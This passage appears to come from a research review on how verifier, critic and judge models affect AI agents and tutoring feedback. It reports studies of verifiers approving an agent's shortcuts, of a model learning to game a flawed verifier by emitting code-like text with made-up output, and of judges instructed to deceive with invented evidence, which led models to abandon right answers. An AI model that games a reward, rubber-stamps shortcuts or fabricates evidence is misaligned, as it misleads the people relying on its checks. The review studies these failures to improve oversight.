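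The 14 models came from several companies, yet more than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14. If each validator had independently missed 75% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed the same one only about 2% of the time. Even if each had missed 85%, this would have happened only about 10% of the time. Different models evidently miss many of the same comments, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

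This experiment could also show whether validators favour their own comments, because the six models whose comments the experts labelled were among the validators. Jain and colleagues don't report that comparison. In the study of feedback on short programs, Chen and colleagues found that the language model, besides overrating its own comments, scored the teaching assistants' comments lower than human raters did. This is weak evidence of such a bias, because general leniency would have raised both sets of scores. But the model may simply have preferred the way language models write, and a verifier from another company could have the same preference.

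### Agreement bias

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agreement bias" for a verifier's tendency to approve whatever it is reviewing. The verifiers in the study watched AI agents carry out tasks on websites and computers, such as buying the cheapest product of a certain kind. In one case, the agent bought the first search result without comparing prices, and the verifier approved and wrote a justification for the shortcut. The Judge that echoed the Tutor's praise for an invalid double negation may have had the same bias.

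Unlike similarity bias, agreement bias doesn't depend on the verifier having done the work. Gemini 2.5 Flash controlled the web agent, and a specialised model controlled the desktop agent. As a verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of the failures, while GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, which had controlled neither agent, caught 40% and 44%. The verifiers saw screenshots and actions instead of the agents' explanations, so they couldn't recognise familiar writing.

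Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by splitting verification into two steps. The model first saw only the task and the opening screen, and described what a successful attempt would involve. It then judged the full attempt with its own description in view. When the task is to find the cheapest product, for example, the description might say that the agent should sort by price, which makes it easier to notice if the agent skipped that step.

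| Verifier | Failures caught: ordinary check | Failures caught: two steps | Successes accepted: ordinary check | Successes accepted: two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 54% | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

The method also led the verifier to reject some successful attempts, though fewer than this table suggests. The table overstates the number because the benchmark counts an agent as successful if it picks the first search result and that result happens to be the cheapest, while the stricter verifier rejects the attempt because the agent never compared prices.

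The better verdicts also led to better feedback. The web agent completed 45% of its tasks alone, 46% when an ordinary verifier commented on its progress and 54% when the verifier used two steps. The learner was an AI agent in the middle of a task, and the researchers didn't test tutoring. A tutoring verifier could label the student's step and write down what a useful hint should mention before it reads the teacher agent's comment.

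That would help only if the verifier can find the error. In the medical study, the models usually repeated their mistakes even when they couldn't see their first answers. Jin and colleagues therefore asked a narrower question than whether the answer is right. Their method, MirageCheck, produces a rival answer and finds a visible detail that would distinguish the two. A fresh call to the same model then examines that detail without seeing either answer, and the result decides whether the original answer stands. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that judged the question independently of the proposed answer.

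In the Simplification exchange, the equivalent question would be whether "if S then D" contains an "and". A model that had just praised the student's reasoning could probably still answer that correctly.

### An independent critic for a weak judge

A pipeline can ask another agent for a specific objection instead of having the verifier devise the narrow question. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this with a strong model that proposed answers and a weaker one that judged them. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check.

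In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge received the answer and the strong model's defence of it. The debate condition added a critic, a second copy of the strong model, which independently assessed whether the answer was right and argued for its conclusion. The researchers scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right answers and wrong ones.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Solved alone: strong model | Solved alone: judge | Gain from adding the critic |
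|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The top three gains were statistically significant and the bottom two differences were not. The larger Qwen pair's gain halved to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, because the original prompt's instruction to be sceptical had made the judge reject too many right answers in the baseline. Adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the critic seems to have contributed more than extra computation.

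In the three successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by reducing how often the judge approved wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one case in which a critic helped the judge. The program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. It failed to reject some impossible totals, but the judge only tried the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the total can never be less than 2n − 1, so three nodes can't give a total of 3. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

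In one failure with the gpt-oss pair, the critic correctly objected that the program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge dismissed the objection by citing a rule for that case that the program didn't contain.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a pairing succeeds only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge alone, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present. The share of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts that involved its own checking fell from 82% to 31%. The experiment had only five pairings, and the three successful ones were also the most capable, so it can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from general ability.

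Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of the judge's verdicts unchanged and did not significantly change its score. One independent critique is therefore enough for this purpose, though rebuttals might still be useful in training.

The same model wrote and critiqued the answer, so a copy can be a useful critic. But the judge came from the same developer in every pairing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic from another developer would have done better.

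The judges in the successful pairings also ended up within 3 points of the critic's score. Elasky and colleagues need a separate judge because they want to supervise strong models that people may not be able to trust. A tutoring system that trusts its strongest model could use that model's verdict without the weaker judge.

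## When the critic is wrong: experiments that control the errors

Most studies of verifier agents can count the verifier's errors but can't control them. A weak verifier may make more errors than a strong one, make different ones, or word them less persuasively, and simply comparing the two verifiers doesn't separate these effects. A few experiments do control the errors, but none involves tutoring. The recipients are AI systems that search for a good predictive model, learn arithmetic or answer questions.

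### A critic that made a search worse

In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied automated machine learning, in which a program searches for the best way to build a predictive model from a table of data. For each dataset they prepared 96 configurations, each a combination of model type, data preparation and settings. In each of eight rounds, the search tries one new configuration and scores it on validation data. A language model, the critic, reads the scores so far, comments on them and names the configuration to try next. Nothing checks this advice, but the search keeps the best configuration it has found, so a bad pick wastes a round without undoing an earlier success.

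To measure what the critic contributed, the researchers compared four arms with the same configurations and the same number of rounds:

- no critic, with every pick made at random
- a second random search, which shows how much luck matters
- the real critic
- an oracle that always picks the untried configuration with the best validation score

They scored the final model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than random picking on seven of eight datasets, typically by about 0.03. On Adult, a set of census records, the search reached 0.68 and random picking reached 0.93. The oracle beat random picking by less than 0.01 on every dataset, so a critic could improve the results here far less than it could harm them.

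The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. If the critic were as likely to help as to harm, losses this one-sided would occur about once in 128 tries. But the critic ran without randomness, so the eight repeats on Adult may have been nearly identical. In an earlier ten-round version of the experiment, the same critic finished only 0.0002 below random picking on Adult. With 250 configurations and 20 rounds, it finished slightly above random picking.

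Better critics did less damage, though larger models did not always do less. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within 0.006 of random picking on all six datasets in a follow-up, while Llama-3.3-70B was worse than random on five of them, by up to 0.031. One model call both wrote the critique and chose the next configuration, so the audit tests the effect of letting a model steer the search, not of the critique's wording.

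### Scattered errors and errors that push one way

Du and colleagues then injected faults into a reference policy that gives good advice, replacing its pick with a bad one in a chosen share of rounds. The bad pick was either random, the worst untried configuration, or the worst one that differed from the current best in a single component, which would look like a sensible small change. This let them vary the frequency and type of error independently.

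Random picks in every round lowered AUC by at most 0.005 on any of the nine datasets. The worst picks in every round lowered it by 0.019 to 0.093. On eight of the datasets, AUC fell by more than 0.01 only once 60% to 90% of the rounds used deliberately bad picks, because one to three good rounds were usually enough to find a strong configuration.

Random advice did little harm partly because good advice helped so little. Replacing every good pick with a random one turns the reference search into a random search, and good advice had beaten random search by only about 0.005 at best. Random advice would do much more harm in a task where good advice helps a lot.

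Suppose 20% of a large number of configurations are good, and the search has eight rounds. Picking at random finds a good one 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), and following a critic that gives random advice works equally well. If a critic instead steers the search to a bad configuration in half the rounds and picks at random in the rest, only four rounds are useful, and the search succeeds 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴).

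In one real run on the Adult dataset, the critic's advice kept pushing the search in the wrong direction. The critic wrote every round that a method called LightGBM had performed well, but after three rounds it moved on to other methods, and its last pick scored 0.651. This didn't hurt the final result, because the search kept the first pick, which had scored 0.930.

Du and colleagues also worked out when a critic can help, by counting how many random picks each round is worth. With probability q the critic is competent, and its pick is as good as the best of m random ones. With probability β its pick can't improve on the best so far, so the round is worth nothing. Otherwise the pick is random and worth one. The average is qm + (1 − q − β), which exceeds one only if

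q(m − 1) > β

The model assumes that scores are independent draws from one distribution and that bad advice in one round doesn't make bad advice more likely in the next. The second assumption is doubtful for a critic with a fixed misunderstanding. The researchers also couldn't measure q, m or β for a real critic.

Even within the model, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. With q = 0.3, m = 3 and β = 0.3, the left side is 0.6. If half of all configurations are good, a round with this critic finds a good one 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick. If only 5% are good, the round finds one 6.3% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick, because choosing the best of three helps most when good options are rare.

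The pattern of errors can matter even more when the recipient learns from them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that rewarded correct answers. With an accurate verifier, the models went from about 20% right to 90%. The researchers then made the verifier wrong in chosen ways:

| Verifier's error | Effect on training |
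|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Slower; one model switched to Chinese |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalled below the normal level |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

In the "python" test, the model learned to write code-like text with made-up output. In another test, the verifier approved wrong answers that were close to the right one. Approving only those on one side of the right answer did more damage than approving those on both sides, even though the verifier made fewer errors that way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that systematic errors are dangerous in training because a model can learn to trigger them, but not random ones.

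Repeated errors might also affect a person more than scattered ones. Suppose a student gets five comments on each of ten logic rules, 30% of the comments are wrong, and the student believes the majority. If the errors are independent, the student gets roughly 16% of the rules wrong, or one or two of the ten. If the teacher agent is always wrong about the same three rules, the student gets all three wrong. A verifier built from the same model might well remove most of the scattered errors and miss the repeated ones. The logic Judge's over-specified hints and the nonexistent faults reported by DeepSeek's proof verifier may also be repeated errors, in which case error counts understate their potential harm.

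### How readily the recipient gives way

A false objection does damage only if the recipient acts on it. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, tested how often models abandon right answers when a judge criticises them. They varied the judge's intent and its evidence. A hypercritical judge objected to every answer, while a malicious judge objected only to right ones. The judge gave no evidence beyond a stock phrase of doubt, invented its evidence, or used real web pages. The researchers told the models to assess the criticism and revise only when it was warranted.

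On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, stock phrases alone cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.5% to 76.0%. When a hypercritical judge invented studies and statistics, accuracy fell to 54.6%. The same treatment lowered the accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, by only about 2 points.

A judge that objects to every answer has detection and false-alarm rates of 1, so the only other rates in the rewriter formula are those that depend on how the recipient responds. The table gives these rates for the judge that uses invented evidence. The share of right answers that the recipient abandons is measured with the malicious judge, which doesn't challenge wrong answers. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

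| Recipient and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ARC | 96.5% | 54.6% | 45% | 58% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ARC | 95.3% | 68.0% | 30% | 39% | 56% |
| o4-mini, ARC | 97.6% | 95.4% | 3% | 34% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, GPQA | 44.1% | 33.9% | 58% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPQA | 38.3% | 29.0% | 66% | 25% | 28% |
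| o4-mini, GPQA | 68.7% | 67.7% | 15% | 32% | 67% |

These differences could decide whether a verifier is worth having. The invented verifier from the start detects 70% of wrong work and objects to 15% of right work. If it criticises a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy falls by about 2 points when the model responds as GPT-4o did on ARC, but rises by about 2 points when it responds as o4-mini did. This matters for systems such as REFINE, in which the teacher agent revises its own comment after the verifier objects, because a teacher agent that accepts objections too readily will spoil its good comments. But the judges in these experiments were instructed to deceive, so an honest verifier's mistaken objections may be easier to resist.

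More capable critics can do more harm when they are wrong. Qwen's accuracy on ARC fell to 68.0% when Qwen itself was the hypercritical judge, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

Real web evidence lowered accuracy the most. Ming and colleagues built the WAFER-QA benchmark from 1,282 questions for which a web search repeatedly found support for an answer other than the official one. Accuracy fell by more than 50% for most models, though not for o4-mini. However, giving way was sometimes reasonable, because the judge's evidence could be factual. For example, one question asks which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material. The official answer is plastic bottles, but the judge cited a refinery whose petroleum coke goes into making aluminium for cans. It would be better to say that both answers are defensible, but the models did this in at most 27% of cases, even when instructed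 to do so where appropriate.

Newer models still differ widely in how often they give up a right answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a question correctly. With reasoning modes off, Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. When models also received one another's arguments, which model received the argument explained 77% of the variation, and which model wrote it explained 12%. Models abandoned 21% of right answers in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes. If that holds for feedback, false alarms would do more damage to comments on essays than to comments on mathematics.

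No single score captures how readily a model yields to pushback. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven frontier models and found that the ones most affected by a flat contradiction were not generally the ones most affected by an open challenge. Low confidence is also not a reliable sign that a model has given in. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that gave up a right answer under pressure assigned the new wrong one an average probability of 92%.

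Making models more stubborn has a drawback, because a model that never changes its answer can't benefit from a correct objection. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving way without new information from changing a wrong answer in response to evidence, and warns that training a model not to do the first can make it worse at the second.

### When checking leaves the recipient with nothing

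A gate avoids the danger of bad rewriting, but its value depends on how well the recipient can do without the feedback. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that answer questions by searching an encyclopedia. The experiment varied only whether the search returned relevant text, misleading text or no evidence. Scores from 0 to 100 measure word overlap with the right answer.

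| Model | Misleading text | No evidence | Relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 | 22.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 52.7 | 65.8 |

All three models did worse with misleading text than with no text, which supports using a gate. A single error did much less harm. Qwen scored 39.1 when only its first search returned misleading text and later searches returned relevant text.

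The researchers then added a gate that ran each search twice and passed on the result only if the two versions shared at least half their words. The gate raised Qwen's score by 0.5, 3.6 and 5.9 points when 30%, 50% and 70% of results were misleading, but it lowered Llama's by 1.7, 3.3 and 4.8 points under the same conditions.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that rejects bad evidence falls back on its own knowledge, which helps only if it has some. Qwen could answer a fair number of the questions without evidence, and Llama almost none. The researchers also split the questions by whether Qwen could answer them from memory. When 70% of the evidence was misleading, the gate raised Qwen's score by about 28 points on questions it knew and lowered it by about 3 on those it didn't. The loss on unfamiliar questions was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and the results didn't consistently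 meet the threshold set in advance, so the researchers call the evidence directional.

The gate's false alarms help explain why a recipient without knowledge could lose. In the Qwen runs, the gate passed no misleading results, but it passed only 51%, 23% and 8% of all results at the three levels. Since 70%, 50% and 30% should have been sound, it must have rejected roughly 28%, 54% and 72% of the sound ones. Only a model that already knows the answer can do without that evidence.

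The same could happen in tutoring. If a gate withholds a doubtful hint, a student who nearly understands Modus Tollens may work it out, but a student who has no idea which rule applies stays stuck. A gate judged by average results could therefore do the most harm to the students who need help most. The remedy would be to give those students other help, such as a worked example a teacher has already checked.

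### From models to students

In these experiments, 30% to 100% of the feedback is bad, far more than is usual in real feedback, so they don't show how much harm errors do at their usual rate. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), 7% of 2,389 AI comments on statistics exams contained errors, even though the model had the correct answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports five factual errors in 3,617 messages that Google's LearnLM drafted for a trial in UK classrooms.

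People also accept wrong feedback. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) found that most participants struggled to notice a chatbot's factual errors, even with access to reading materials and the internet. According to the Stevens Institute of Technology, participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. The comparison group used an error-free chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether withholding the wrong messages would have been enough to prevent the lower scores.

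Wrong feedback may not always harm learning, however. Nagashima et al. (2026) point to research in which students gained a deeper understanding by finding and correcting errors in worked examples, and argue that the effect depends on how learners engage with the mistake. Some learners can also check the feedback. A programming student who follows a bad hint can run the tests and go back to the earlier version, much as the search kept its best configuration.
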